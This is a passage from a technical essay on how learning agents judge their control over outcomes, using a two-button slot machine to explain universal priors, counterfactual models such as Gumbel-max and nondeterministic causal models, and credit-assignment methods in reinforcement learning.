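A single miss brings the rule's odds to zero, because the rule gave a miss no chance of happening. A fair coin matches a rule 20 times in a row from the start only about once in a million attempts, so a rule 20 bits longer than the coin hypothesis rarely becomes as probable as it. Even with a thousand such rules, the chance that any of them ever would is at most about one in a thousand. If one did, the agent would expect the recommended button to pay three times in four, although it pays only half the time. The mistake would be brief, because the first miss arrives two rounds later on average.

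The agent may act on the rule long before it thinks the rule is likely to be true. Under the coin hypothesis the buttons are equally good, so even a one-in-a-million belief in the rule breaks the tie. This superstition does no harm as long as the buttons really are equal. If each press of B lost the agent 0.01 points, it would need a belief of more than 1 per cent in the rule before it pressed B when the rule favoured it, and it would reach that level after 14 matches.

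One miss does not refute a rule that allows for error. Suppose a rule recommends the same buttons but is right only three times in four. A program can implement it by reading two random bits each round and reversing the payout when both are 1. A match now multiplies the odds by 1.5, and a miss halves them. The rule would need 35 matches in a row to overcome a 20-bit handicap. A fair coin gives roughly as many misses as matches, and one of each multiplies the odds by 0.75, so the agent's confidence in the rule falls gradually.

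The agent could also keep the original rule by adding exceptions, such as "except in round 21", but each one makes the program longer. About half the rounds of a fair coin would be exceptions, so listing them would take about as many bits as recording the payouts, and the amended rule would gain no advantage over the coin hypothesis.

### Deterministic rules without a tape

An agent that considers only deterministic rules, and has no random tape, cannot attribute a streak to luck. Suppose it starts with 2^20 equally likely rules, each of which fixes what both buttons would pay in every round. If the machine is a fair coin, each rule has a one-half chance of matching the outcome of each round. On average, about a thousand rules still fit after 10 rounds, and one after 20. If only one rule fits, the agent is certain of it, and therefore certain of what the button it did not press would have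 paid.

If that rule's entries look like coin flips, at least one button pays in three-quarters of the rounds. The agent expects to pick a paying button whenever there is one, and so to win 75 per cent of the time, but it wins 50 per cent. By round 30, the chance that any rule still fits the results is below one in a thousand. Once none does, every hypothesis has probability zero and Bayes' rule is undefined.

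Hutter's 2011 article describes a learner that predicts by majority vote among the rules that have fit all the data so far. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of those rules, so a learner that starts with 2^20 rules makes at most 20 errors if one of them is true. A fair coin violates that condition, and adding more rules does not fully solve the problem. A large enough collection always contains some rule that fits the data, even if that rule just lists every payout so far. An agent that adopts the shortest rule that fits will therefore always have a deterministic explanation for its wins.

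M is also built entirely from deterministic programs, so determinism alone does not cause the false belief in control. M avoids it by adding up the weight of all the tapes that would make Copy produce the observed payouts, including those that lead to different payouts in the next round. Priors that restrict the programs in other ways need their own analysis. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) studied priors that give little weight to sequences that take a long time to compute. They proved that Jürgen Schmidhuber's original version predicts deterministic sequences computable in polynomial time, but left open how well it predicts random ones. Their own variant also predicts sequences from any probability distribution that a program can estimate in polynomial time.

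### Beliefs that the agent never tests

An agent can discover that a rule is wrong only by taking an action whose result the rule mispredicts. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) uses this fact to construct a "dogmatic prior" for any computable policy. The prior gives a very high weight to the hypothesis that the world behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. The prior is still a universal mixture. As long as the agent follows the policy, the hypothesis makes the same predictions as the ordinary universal mixture, so its weight never changes. AIXI departs from the policy only if it expects very little reward from following it.

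At the two-button machine the policy could be "always press A". The agent then believes that one press of B would end all payouts, a strong belief about its control over the odds. Suppose a repair has raised B's chance of paying to 3/4, and the agent knows this but still thinks this dogma might be true. Over 1,000 rounds, it expects 500 points from pressing A, and it expects 750 points multiplied by its probability that the dogma is false from pressing B. If it gives the dogma a probability above one third, it will keep pressing A, and the results will never lead it to try B.

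No program can compute M or AIXI exactly, so any real agent must use an approximation, which can lead it to believe falsely that it has control even without a lucky streak. Suwandi analyses a predictor that closely matches the ideal mixture on the histories that some training policy produces. Training error here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits the predictor needs to encode a training episode. This error does not depend on the predictor's forecasts for actions that never occur in training, so those forecasts can be anything.

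In one of Suwandi's examples, adapted here to the buttons, the agent makes 20 presses and then has one chance at a payout. Every sequence of presses pays half the time, except that pressing A all 20 times pays a quarter of the time. The learned predictor gives that sequence a three-quarters chance. Random presses in training produce it about once in a million episodes, so the training error is less than a millionth of a bit. An agent that plans with this predictor will choose that sequence because it looks the best, and will win a quarter of the time instead of half. The false rule's length doesn't protect the agent here, because the agent never weighed the rule against the coin hypothesis.

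An approximate predictor can also miss control that the agent really has. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, studied approximate predictors that only watch, and Suwandi extended the analysis to agents that act. For an environment μ, the total squared prediction error is at most of the order of

K(μ) + κ × η × 2^K(μ)

Here η is the training error in bits, and κ measures how much more often the agent's policy reaches a given history and action than the training policy did. An agent that always presses B has a κ of at most 100 if the training policy pressed B throughout one episode in 100. Suwandi proved that the error can be this large for infinitely many computable environments.

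Suppose the coin hypothesis takes 10 bits, a rule the agent could use to win takes 30, and κ is 1. With a training error of a millionth of a bit, the second term is about 0.001 for the coin and about 1,000 for the rule. A predictor can therefore predict coins very well and still fail for a long time on a machine the agent could control. If training rarely included the presses that matter, κ makes the possible error even larger. Suwandi's results assume a finite number of rounds and hypotheses whose probabilities add up to 1, so they do not automatically extend to AIXI, which uses semimeasures, whose probabilities can add up to less than 1.

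## What would have happened otherwise

Suppose an agent at the two-button machine presses A and wins nothing. The agent can't tell from the long-run odds of the two buttons whether B would have won in that particular round. It can work out an answer using a hidden-state model, but models that fit the same data lead to different answers.

### Pearl's three steps

Pearl's method for answering a counterfactual question with a hidden-state model has three steps.

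1. *Infer the hidden state.* Use what happened to update the probabilities of the possible values of u.
2. *Change the action.* Replace the action taken with the alternative, and leave the updated beliefs about u alone.
3. *Recompute.* Apply f to the new action and each possible value of u, then add up the probabilities of the values that lead to the outcome in question.

At the machine, a loss with A rules out the response types "both" and "only A". The types "only B" and "neither" remain. Their original probabilities were 1/2 − t and t, where t is the probability that both buttons would pay, and these add up to 1/2. B would have paid only in the type "only B", so

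P(B would have paid | A lost) = (1/2 − t) / (1/2) = 1 − 2t

| Coupling | t | Chance that B would have paid, after a loss with A | Chance that B would have paid, after a win with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Same | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Opposite | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Without the first step, the agent would get 1/2 in every case, which is just the ordinary probability that B pays.

The agent could not learn which row applies even from a perfect experiment, because the odds are the same in all three. Unequal odds narrow the possibilities. Suppose a repair raises B's chance of paying to 3/4. A loses in half of all rounds and B would lose in only a quarter, so B would have paid in at least half of the rounds in which A loses. After a loss with A, the chance that B would have paid is therefore somewhere between 1/2 and 1, but the odds do not determine where.

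### Choosing a coupling by rule

A modeller who wants a single answer can add a principle that selects a coupling. Michael Oberst and David Sontag proposed one, *counterfactual stability*, in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019). Suppose outcome i occurred. Let p be the probabilities of the outcomes under the action taken, and p′ their probabilities under the alternative. Stability rules out a change from i to another outcome j whenever

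p′ᵢ / pᵢ ≥ p′ⱼ / pⱼ

Under stability, a different action could have led to j only if it would have multiplied the probability of j by a larger factor than the probability of i. With only two outcomes, stability implies *monotonicity*, the assumption that an action that makes success more likely never turns a success into a failure.

A *Gumbel-max model* is a hidden-state model that satisfies this condition. For each possible outcome j, it draws a random number gⱼ from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. The outcome with the highest score, log pⱼ + gⱼ, occurs. With Gumbel draws, outcome j occurs with probability exactly pⱼ. To answer a counterfactual question, the modeller infers what the numbers g could have been, keeps them fixed and replaces p with p′.

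Stability follows from two inequalities. If i won under the actual action and j would have won under the alternative, then

log pᵢ + gᵢ > log pⱼ + gⱼ

log p′ⱼ + gⱼ > log p′ᵢ + gᵢ

Adding the two inequalities cancels the random numbers and leaves p′ⱼ / pⱼ > p′ᵢ / pᵢ. The outcome can therefore change from i to j only if j's probability is multiplied by a larger factor than i's.

At the original machine, switching buttons leaves both probabilities at 1/2, so all the ratios equal 1. Stability then implies that pressing B would also have lost, which is the "same" coupling. At the repaired machine, stability implies that after a loss with A, there is a 1/2 chance that B would have paid, the lowest the odds allow. In both cases, stability selects the coupling in which the choice of button matters least often. An agent that assumes stability will therefore conclude that it had as little control over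 past outcomes as is consistent with its data.

The result also depends on how the modeller describes the outcomes. Suppose the modeller records a name each round instead of a payout: the name of the pressed button if it pays, and the name of the other button if it does not. This record contains the same information. At the original machine, each name has probability 1/2 whichever button the agent presses, so stability now keeps the name fixed. After a loss with A, the name is B. Pressing B would have produced the name B again, which means a payout, so the same principle now gives the "opposite" coupling.

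With three or more outcomes, Gumbel-max is only one of many models that satisfy stability. Lally and colleagues show the difference in a small *Markov decision process* (MDP), which is a POMDP whose state the agent can see. From state 0, the agent moves to state 1 with probability 0.4 and to states 0 and 2 with probability 0.3 each. In this example, it moves to state 1. From state 1, the agent moves to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. If it had started this step in state 1 instead, stability would rule out neither result, but the Gumbel-max model would change their probabilities to 0.35 and 0.65. Because state 1 had the highest score in the observed step, the scores for states 0 and 2 are limited, so chance is less likely to overcome state 2's advantage.

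Lally and colleagues find this unreasonable because state 2 becomes more likely even though the agent could have reached it from state 0 and did not. They add an assumption called *counterfactual monotonicity*, under which the outcome that occurred must not become less likely than its ordinary probability, and an outcome that could have occurred but did not must not become more likely. In this example, the two assumptions together restore 0.4 and 0.6. The new assumption has its own drawback, because it excludes the "opposite" machine, where a loss with A makes a loss with B impossible.

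### Bounds over every compatible model

The alternative to choosing a coupling is to report every answer that the data allow. Lally and colleagues treat the probabilities of the response types as unknowns, require them to reproduce the MDP's transition probabilities, and find the smallest and largest counterfactual probability that results. The number of response types makes a direct search impractical, but they proved that the bounds have simple formulas. Suppose the observed outcome had probability p, and the outcome in question has ordinary probability q under a different action. With no further assumptions, its counterfactual probability lies between

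max(0, (q − (1 − p)) / p) and min(1, q / p)

For the original machine, p and q are both 1/2, and the bounds are 0 and 1. If p and q were both 0.9, the bounds would be about 0.89 and 1. The coupling therefore matters much less when the environment is nearly predictable.

The researchers then looked for policies that would have done better than an observed sequence of actions, judging each policy by its worst result within the bounds. They compared these policies with ones that assume a Gumbel-max model. The table shows the average worst-case total reward over 100 observed paths. The parameter p in the two grid tasks measures how predictable the agent's moves are.

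| Task | Policy based on bounds | Policy based on Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, p = 0.9 | 346 | 304 |
| Grid, p = 0.4 | −81.4 | −230 |
| Sepsis treatment | 1,660 | −85.4 |
| Frozen lake | 37.3 | 2.56 |
| Aircraft | −99.0 | −221 |

The bounds-based policy was certain to do best in this comparison because it maximises the quantity in the table. The size of the gaps is more informative, since it measures how much an agent could lose by trusting the wrong causal model. Caution can also lower average performance. For one sepsis path that ended in catastrophe, the Gumbel-max policy earned more on average across a sample of compatible models.

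The bounds can be wide, with an average width of 0.100 in the more predictable grid and 0.646 in the noisier one. Adding stability and monotonicity reduced these averages only to 0.082 and 0.552. However, the averages exclude transitions with an upper bound of zero. Stability works by setting some upper bounds to zero, so the averages may understate its effect.

In another test, the researchers used paths from one policy to estimate the average return of a better one. The Gumbel-max estimate came close to the true value, but this is not evidence for its coupling, because any coupling that fits the ordinary odds will pass a test of averages. At the two-button machine, for example, A wins as often as it loses, and averaging the last two columns of the first table gives 1/2 in every row.

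These calculations assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) extends the method to probabilities estimated from data. The extended method computes a confidence interval for each transition, then finds bounds that hold for every set of probabilities within the intervals and every hidden-state model compatible with them. In the more predictable grid, the evaluated policy has a true average return of 333. The average bounds from different amounts of data were as follows:

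| Simulated paths used to estimate the MDP | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 |
| Exact probabilities known | 249 | 387 |

More data brings the bounds closer to those in the last row but cannot narrow them beyond that. The remaining gap of 138 points comes entirely from not knowing the coupling.

The extended method also finds the smallest number of actions the agent would have had to change to guarantee a given expected reward. On one grid path, the agent ended up in a fire. Changing one action would have kept it out of the fire on most counterfactual paths, but none of those paths reached the goal. With two changes, more than 60 per cent of paths reached the goal, even under the least favourable possible transition probabilities. The Gumbel-max model often gave a number of changes that was too low, so an agent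 relying on it would overestimate how easily it could have avoided a failure.

### Counterfactuals without a hidden state

Another response is to drop the assumption that anything fixed B's result in rounds when nobody pressed it. *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024) replaces the function f, which returns one value, with one that returns a set of possible values. For a patient who will certainly die without treatment but may recover with it, the function returns {death} for no treatment and {death, recovery} for treatment. A probabilistic version assigns a probability to each value in the set.

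Under Beckers's rule for counterfactuals, *actualized refinement*, an outcome is evidence only about the causes that were present. After a loss with A, the modeller sets the probability of losing with A to 1 and leaves B's distribution unchanged, so the chance that B would have paid is still 1/2.

The independent coupling also gives 1/2, but the number means something different there. In the independent hidden-state model, either B would have paid or B would not have paid, and 1/2 measures the agent's ignorance of which is true. In Beckers's model, neither statement is true. B might have paid and might not have, and there is nothing further to know. Beckers thereby rejects a principle called *conditional excluded middle*, which requires one of the two "would" statements to be true. The philosopher David Lewis also rejected it in 1973.

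The answer of 1/2 also depends on the strong assumption that the model includes every cause of the payout. At the "opposite" machine, a model with only the press and the payout leaves out the coin that decides where the prize is. If the modeller adds the coin as a variable, a loss with A shows that the prize was behind B. Pressing B would not have changed the coin, so B would certainly have paid.

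In *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Watson and Beckers (2026) proved that dropping determinism does not by itself narrow the range of answers. If the model may be missing causes, deterministic and nondeterministic models allow exactly the same joint probabilities for the action and its possible outcomes, so the range for the two-button machine is still 0 to 1. The single answer of 1/2 therefore comes from assuming that no cause is missing. Beckers thinks this assumption is easiest to justify for systems people have built, such as computer programs and manufacturing processes.

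Nondeterminism also changes what it means for an outcome to depend on an action. In Beckers (2025), *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, an outcome depends on an action if it *might* have been different under another action. If a machine's outcomes are caused only by the buttons and pure chance, every win and loss meets this condition. If dependence instead requires that the outcome *would certainly* have been different, none of them meet it. In the independent hidden-state model, the press makes a difference in exactly half of the rounds. All three conclusions are consistent with the same odds.

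### Morgenbesser's coin

An example attributed to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser tests any account of counterfactuals that allows real chance. Someone declines to bet on the toss of a truly random coin, and the coin lands heads. Most people say this person would have won by betting on heads, because the bet would not have affected the coin. But nothing had determined the result when the person declined, so the coin might land tails if chance ran again from that moment, as in the forum note on POMDPs.

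A hidden-state model gives the intuitive answer that the coin would still have landed heads if the agent had bet differently, because the modeller infers the state that produced heads and keeps it fixed. Beckers's rule gives the same answer without a hidden state. Under this rule, only events downstream of the changed action can turn out differently. The bet does not change any cause of the coin's landing, so the coin keeps its actual result.

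The answer changes if the bet affects the toss. If anyone who bets must toss the coin themselves, betting would have replaced the actual toss with another one, and Beckers's rule gives a chance of 1/2. A hidden-state model can give any chance from 0 to 1, depending on how it couples the two tosses. The same distinction applies to the buttons. If the machine tosses its coin before the press, the result stands whichever button the agent chooses, but if each button triggers its own toss, no toss for B ever took place.

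### The dispute between Dawid and Pearl

In a hidden-state model of a medical treatment, each patient has one predetermined response with the treatment and another without it. In Beckers's summary, Dawid objected in 2000 that causal inference does not need these responses and that belief in them rests on assumptions about the world that the evidence does not support. Dawid and the statistician Stephen Senn renewed the objection in 2023, arguing in a passage Beckers quotes that predetermined responses make sense only if the laws of physics and the present state of the universe fix the entire future. Even then, a patient's response could depend on conditions that arise after the treatment. Doctors also lack the information to predict the future exactly, so their predictions have to be probabilistic anyway.

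According to Beckers, Pearl holds that the randomness in such data reflects ignorance of real details, such as a patient's physiology and medical history. The hidden state summarises those details. Pearl also argues that counterfactuals, or claims about what would have happened, can be defined only within a deterministic model of this kind.

Beckers's nondeterministic models define counterfactuals without determinism, so they are a counterexample to that last claim. Beckers also argues that a realistic hidden state may not exist even in a deterministic world. Suppose a process has three basic states, 1, 2 and 3, which lead to outcomes a, b and c respectively. A coarser model records only whether the state is 1. When it is not, the outcome could be b or c, so the modeller needs another variable to tell states 2 and 3 apart. Beckers requires that every combination of values be possible, so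 the new variable would also need at least two possible values when the state is 1. But state 1 is basic and has no further details for those values to represent, so no realistic variable can meet this requirement.

One objection is that the modeller should have recorded the state itself. Beckers answers that nobody has a general, non-circular test for which variables are the right ones. The argument assumes that a most basic level of description exists, and it does not show that hidden states are unreal in any particular case. In the "opposite" machine, for example, the coin is real and an engineer could find it.

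The dispute matters in practice when a decision-maker cares about harm as well as average results. In a trial that both sides have discussed, 49 per cent of treated patients recovered, compared with 21 per cent of untreated patients. Dawid and Senn would treat because the recovery rate is higher with treatment. Scott Mueller and Pearl would also consider how many patients the treatment harms, meaning those who would have recovered only without it. The proof that equivalent models rank policies the same way does not cover the goal of limiting this harm, because that goal depends on outcomes that never occur.

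Watson and Beckers work through the example using the rule that a patient should be treated only if benefit is more than three times as likely as harm. The probability of benefit is 28 percentage points higher than the probability of harm, so the rule is met only if the probability of harm is below 14 per cent. They also add a hypothetical study of patients who chose their own treatment, and compare what different assumptions imply.

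| Data and assumptions | Possible probability of harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Trial only | 0 to 21% | Undecided |
| Trial and observational study | 0 to 16% | Undecided |
| Both, if treatment never lowers anyone's chance of recovery | 0 to 11.5% | Treat |
| Both, if treatment never turns a recovery into a failure | 0 | Treat |

The third row shows a benefit of nondeterministic models. In a hidden-state model where every response is fixed, the assumptions in the last two rows are equivalent, because each patient's chance of recovery is either 0 or 1. If chance plays a real part, a treatment can improve every patient's odds, and a treated patient can still fail to recover when they would have recovered without it.

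This also makes harm harder to interpret. At a two-button machine with no hidden causes, switching from A to B would turn a win into a loss in a quarter of rounds, although the switch doesn't change the odds. Watson and Beckers point out that the threshold of three to one was chosen with fixed responses in mind. A decision-maker who accepts real chance might tolerate a higher probability of harm, because some of the harm is only luck.

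### When the source of randomness is known

Language models are a case where everyone agrees that a hidden state exists. A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program then picks one using a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic program whose output looks random. What would the model have written if the user had entered a different prompt?

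Both Chatzi and colleagues (2025) and Ravfogel and colleagues (2025) published methods for answering such questions. Their methods use a Gumbel-max model to generate the alternative text from the same random numbers as the original. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that it is enough to run the language model again on the new prompt. Each token depends on all the text before it, including the prompt, so changing the prompt changes the causes of every token. Under Beckers's rule, nothing from the original run then carries over.

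A small example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose one prompt leads to "red" or "green" with equal probability, and another leads to "green" or "blue" with equal probability. The user enters the first prompt and gets "green". The table gives the chance of each output if the user had entered the second prompt instead.

| Method | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model again | 1/2 | 1/2 |
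| Gumbel-max | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Reuse the actual random number, vocabulary order red, green, blue | 0 | 1 |
| Reuse the actual random number, vocabulary order green, red, blue | 1 | 0 |

The last two rows use a common sampling method. The program draws a number between 0 and 1, then goes through the vocabulary in order, adding up probabilities until the total exceeds that number. With the order red, green, blue, the first prompt gives "green" only if the number is at least 1/2, and any such number gives "blue" for the second prompt. Moving "green" to the front reverses the answer, even though vocabulary order doesn't affect the probability of any text.

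Beckers cites this kind of sensitivity as a reason not to reuse the actual random number. If the generator takes its starting value from the clock, the answer could depend on whether the user entered the prompt on Tuesday or Wednesday. People who use a language model intend its sampling to be random and regard the generator as an implementation detail. Beckers also objects that the Gumbel-max method mixes two interpretations. It treats the random numbers as part of the model by keeping them fixed, but it first replaces the sampling program, which treats that program as outside the model.

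According to Beckers, the two groups defend their method as useful and accept that stability does not suit every purpose. Giving two language models the same random numbers, for instance, lets researchers compare their quality with fewer samples. But stability favours answers close to the original, so it does not suit someone looking for a small change to a prompt that would have led to a very different answer. Beckers shows that a user who wants stability can impose it without any hidden state, by removing the outcomes it forbids and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. In the colour example, stability forbids neither "green" nor "blue", so the chances stay at one half each. The Gumbel-max figure of 2/3 comes from the particular distribution of its random numbers.

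## Dividing an outcome between action and luck

An agent that presses A and wins has to decide how much of the win came from the press and how much from luck. This problem is called *credit assignment*. It becomes harder when the agent takes a hundred actions and only one matters.

### Policy gradients and baselines

A *policy-gradient* method gives the policy adjustable parameters, θ, and shifts them slightly after each episode. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams introduced in 1992, makes every action the agent took more likely in proportion to the *return*, G, the total reward that followed it. A common version first subtracts a *baseline*, b:

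change in θ is proportional to ∇ log π(a | x) × (G − b)

Here π(a | x) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation x, and ∇ log π(a | x) is the direction to move θ to make action a more likely. The usual baseline is V(x), the average return from situation x, so the agent reinforces an action only when the return is above that average.

As long as b does not depend on the action, subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged. The average of ∇ log π over the policy's own choices is the sum of π × ∇ log π over all actions. This equals the gradient of the sum of the probabilities, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. The baseline changes the *variance*, which measures how widely single updates scatter around their average. With less scatter, the agent needs fewer episodes to learn.

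An agent can use V(x) to compare an outcome with what usually happens. With a hidden-state model, it can also compare the outcome with what another action would have produced on the same occasion.

### Credit at the two-button machine

Let the credit for pressing A be A's payout minus what B would have paid in the same round. If the agent cannot be sure what B would have paid, it subtracts B's expected payout.

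| Coupling | Credit after a win with A | Credit after a loss with A | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Same | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opposite | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Three agents with identical records can thus give the same winning press full credit, half credit or none. They still agree about what to do next, because the average credit for A is A's chance of paying minus B's, whatever the coupling. This holds because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages.

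At the repaired machine, B pays three times in four. If B pays whenever A does, a win with A gets a credit of 0 and a loss gets −0.5. If the two buttons pay together as rarely as the odds allow, a win with A gets +0.5 and a loss gets −1. The average credit for A is −0.25 in both cases, and both agents learn to press B.

### Skill and luck from the odds alone

An agent can also divide an outcome between action and luck without assuming a hidden state. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) begins with two people who each pick lottery numbers, one of whom wins a million dollars. The winner's choice led to the prize, but both choices had the same expected value, so the win was luck.

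To make this exact, they treat chance as a second player, "nature", which chooses the next state after the agent acts. Each player's move earns the amount by which it changes the expected return:

skill(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

luck(s, a, s′) = V(s′) − the average of V over the states that could have followed

V(s) is the expected return from state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a there. The skill term, Q(s, a) − V(s), is the *advantage* of the agent's action, a standard tool in reinforcement learning. The luck term, r + V(s′) − Q(s, a), is nature's advantage, where r is the reward received and s′ is the next state. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the return is exactly V of the starting state plus all the skill and luck terms.

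At the repaired machine, an agent that presses each button half the time expects 5/8 of a point. Pressing A lowers that to 1/2, and a win then raises it to 1:

1 = 5/8 − 1/8 + 1/2

At the original machine, skill is always 0 and luck is +1/2 or −1/2. The split is the same under every coupling because it uses only the odds. Even at the "opposite" machine, where the press determines every payout, all the variation counts as luck. If the window in the case were opened, the coin's position would become part of the state. Pressing the right button would then be worth +1/2 in skill, and luck would be 0. The split therefore measures control over the odds, given what the modeller counts as the state.

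Pan and Schölkopf estimate V, skill and luck together by fitting their sum to observed returns. Skill must average to zero over the policy's choices, and luck must average to zero over the possible next states. Since the agent does not know the transition probabilities, a separate neural network learns to sort transitions into 16 kinds of moves that nature can make.

The researchers tested the method on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, with agents that learned partly from experience gathered under older policies. They trained each agent for 10 million frames and repeated each setting 20 times. The table gives average scores for agents that learned from 32-step stretches of play.

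| Game | Transitions | Neither term | Skill only | Skill and luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | Random | 2.0 | 215 | 269 |
| Freeway | Random | 8.2 | 58.8 | 62.9 |
| Seaquest | Random | 4.0 | 822 | 1,225 |
| Breakout | Deterministic | 3,179 | 8,120 | 7,372 |
| Space Invaders | Deterministic | 308 | 12,560 | 14,970 |

The luck term helped in all three random games and made no clear difference in Breakout. It also helped in Space Invaders, which is surprising because luck is zero in a deterministic game for an agent that sees the full state. The agent probably benefits because it sees only part of the state and can treat the hidden part as chance. The extra network raised training time from about 2 hours to about 15.

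Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, work backwards from the result instead. Let h(a | x, z) be the probability that the agent took action a, given that it ended up with return z. The action's credit is z multiplied by

1 − π(a | x) / h(a | x, z)

At the repaired machine, an agent that presses both buttons equally often gets 40 per cent of its wins from A. The factor for a win with A is 1 − 0.5/0.4 = −0.25. Pressing A wins half the time, so the average credit for pressing it is −1/8, which matches the skill term above.

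At the original machine, each button produces half of all wins, and the factor is always 0. Harutyunyan and colleagues interpret the factor as the action's impact if everything else stays the same, including the randomness of the environment. This is right for the "same" machine but wrong for the "opposite" one, where pressing the other button with the coin unchanged would have turned every win into a loss. The formula can't distinguish the two machines because it too uses only the odds.

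The method can still reduce noise. In one test, the agent's first action determined whether a chain of states ended in a reward or a penalty, and the states in between added random rewards. Over 100 runs, a version that conditions on later states rather than on the return handled the noise best. The return-based version did about as well as an ordinary policy gradient, because it also had to learn the noise distribution.

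### Replaying an inferred hidden state

Buesing and colleagues apply Pearl's three steps to whole episodes. They infer a hidden state that could have produced a recorded episode, run another policy from that state, and let the agent learn from the replay.

If the model is correct, the replays provably give the same results on average as fresh simulations, so hindsight does not improve the average estimate. Hindsight helps when the agent knows the rules of the environment but has a poor model of which hidden states are common, because real episodes show which ones occur.

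The researchers tested this on a version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes three boxes onto three targets in a 10 × 10 grid. At each step, every tile had a 90 per cent chance of appearing empty whatever it contained. The hidden state was the starting layout. The model received the true rules of movement, observation and reward, so it only had to learn which starting layouts were likely.

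Without data from the episode, the model often generated layouts that no player could solve, and its estimates of a policy's performance were far off. The estimates improved as the researchers gave it more of each 50-step episode, and were accurate with the full episode. This held for three policies, ranging from almost perfect to almost random. *Importance sampling*, a standard method that reweights recorded episodes without a model, had a relative error above 0.8 for all three. Policies trained on the replays also outperformed policies trained on layouts generated without episode data.

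In this puzzle, replays can give a true answer about a single episode because the layout is real and the rules are deterministic. The agent must still infer the layout correctly, and in these experiments the inference network was trained with access to the true layouts. Buesing and colleagues warn that an agent with poor inference may blame its own action for a failure that the environment caused. It would then be too optimistic about the alternatives.

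### Hindsight information in the baseline

Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, look for a similar benefit without a model of the environment. In their example, Alice plays football with strangers. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan turns out to be excellent and they win. Before the game, Alice would have put their chance of winning at 50 per cent, so an ordinary policy gradient treats the win as better than expected and reinforces her mistakes. If the baseline accounts for Megan's skill, the win is expected and Alice's actions get almost no credit.

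Let Φ stand for any information from the rest of the episode, and let V(x, Φ) be the average return given both the situation and that information. Theorem 2 states that if the action is independent of Φ given x, the average gradient of the expected return is the average of

the sum over steps t of γᵗ × ∇ log π(aₜ | xₜ) × (Gₜ − V(xₜ, Φₜ))

where γ is a discount factor that reduces the weight of later rewards. The theorem also states that

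the average of (Gₜ − V(xₜ, Φₜ))² ≤ the average of (Gₜ − V(xₜ))²

Hindsight therefore leaves the average update unchanged, and the scatter of the credit can only shrink or stay the same.

The proof needs independence for the same reason that an ordinary baseline must not depend on the action. If Φ carries no information about the action, ∇ log π still averages to zero for each value of Φ, and the baseline term disappears. Otherwise, the baseline can absorb part of the action's effect. At the repaired machine, suppose Φ is the payout itself. The baseline then equals the return in every round, so every action gets zero credit and the agent never learns that B is better. Mesnard and colleagues call this a form of "learned helplessness", in which the agent attributes everything to chance.

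Their algorithm learns what to include in Φ. One network takes the whole episode as input and produces a summary that helps predict the return. A second network is trained to predict the action from that summary, and the first is penalized whenever the summary makes this prediction more accurate than one based on the policy's own probabilities.

The researchers first tested this on a one-step task. The agent sees a number from −10 to 10 and should answer with the same number. Its reward is the negative squared error plus random noise, and it also gets feedback that combines the number, its answer and the noise. As the noise grew, the ordinary policy gradient did much worse, while the new method was largely unaffected. With very little noise, the new method did worse than the policy gradient. Its summary still contained some information about the action, so the agent attributed part of its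 own effect to chance. Weakening the penalty made performance much worse.

A longer task has three rooms. The agent can pick up a key in the first for no reward, collect ten apples in the second and use the key to open a door in the third for 1 point. In the noisy version, the apples in each episode are randomly either all worth 1 point or all worth 10, so they add 10 or 100 points and make the key's effect on the total hard to detect. An ordinary *actor-critic* method, a policy gradient with a learned estimate of V, needed around 3 billion steps before it opened the door 80 per cent of the time. The hindsight method learned much faster. When every apple was worth 1 point, both methods solved the task.

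In a third test, agents faced up to six tasks in a mixed order, some with large rewards and some with small ones. The hindsight method solved all of them in under 500 million steps. After 2 billion steps, the actor-critic method had still learned only the tasks with large rewards.

Theorem 2 requires statistical independence, which is weaker than causal independence. At the original two-button machine, both buttons pay half the time, so the payout is statistically independent of the press. That makes the payout valid hindsight information, and using it gives the press zero credit in every round. Zero credit is correct for learning, because neither button is better, but it accurately describes what the press did in a given round only for the "same" machine.

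Mesnard and colleagues need a further assumption to interpret V(x, Φ) and its counterpart for single actions as counterfactuals. Their Theorem 4 requires the causal model to be *faithful*, meaning that variables are independent only because of the structure of the causal diagram, not because effects cancel out. The "opposite" machine violates this assumption because its payout depends on the press, but the gains and losses cancel exactly. An agent that knows only presses and payouts cannot check whether the assumption holds.

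### Shapley values over replayed actions

When several actions combine to produce a result, changing them one at a time may not divide the credit sensibly. If two keys are both needed to open a safe, removing either one loses everything. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, use the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. For an episode of T actions, the credit for action t is

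the sum over all sets Z of other actions of |Z|! × (T − |Z| − 1)! / T! × [f(Z and t) − f(Z)]

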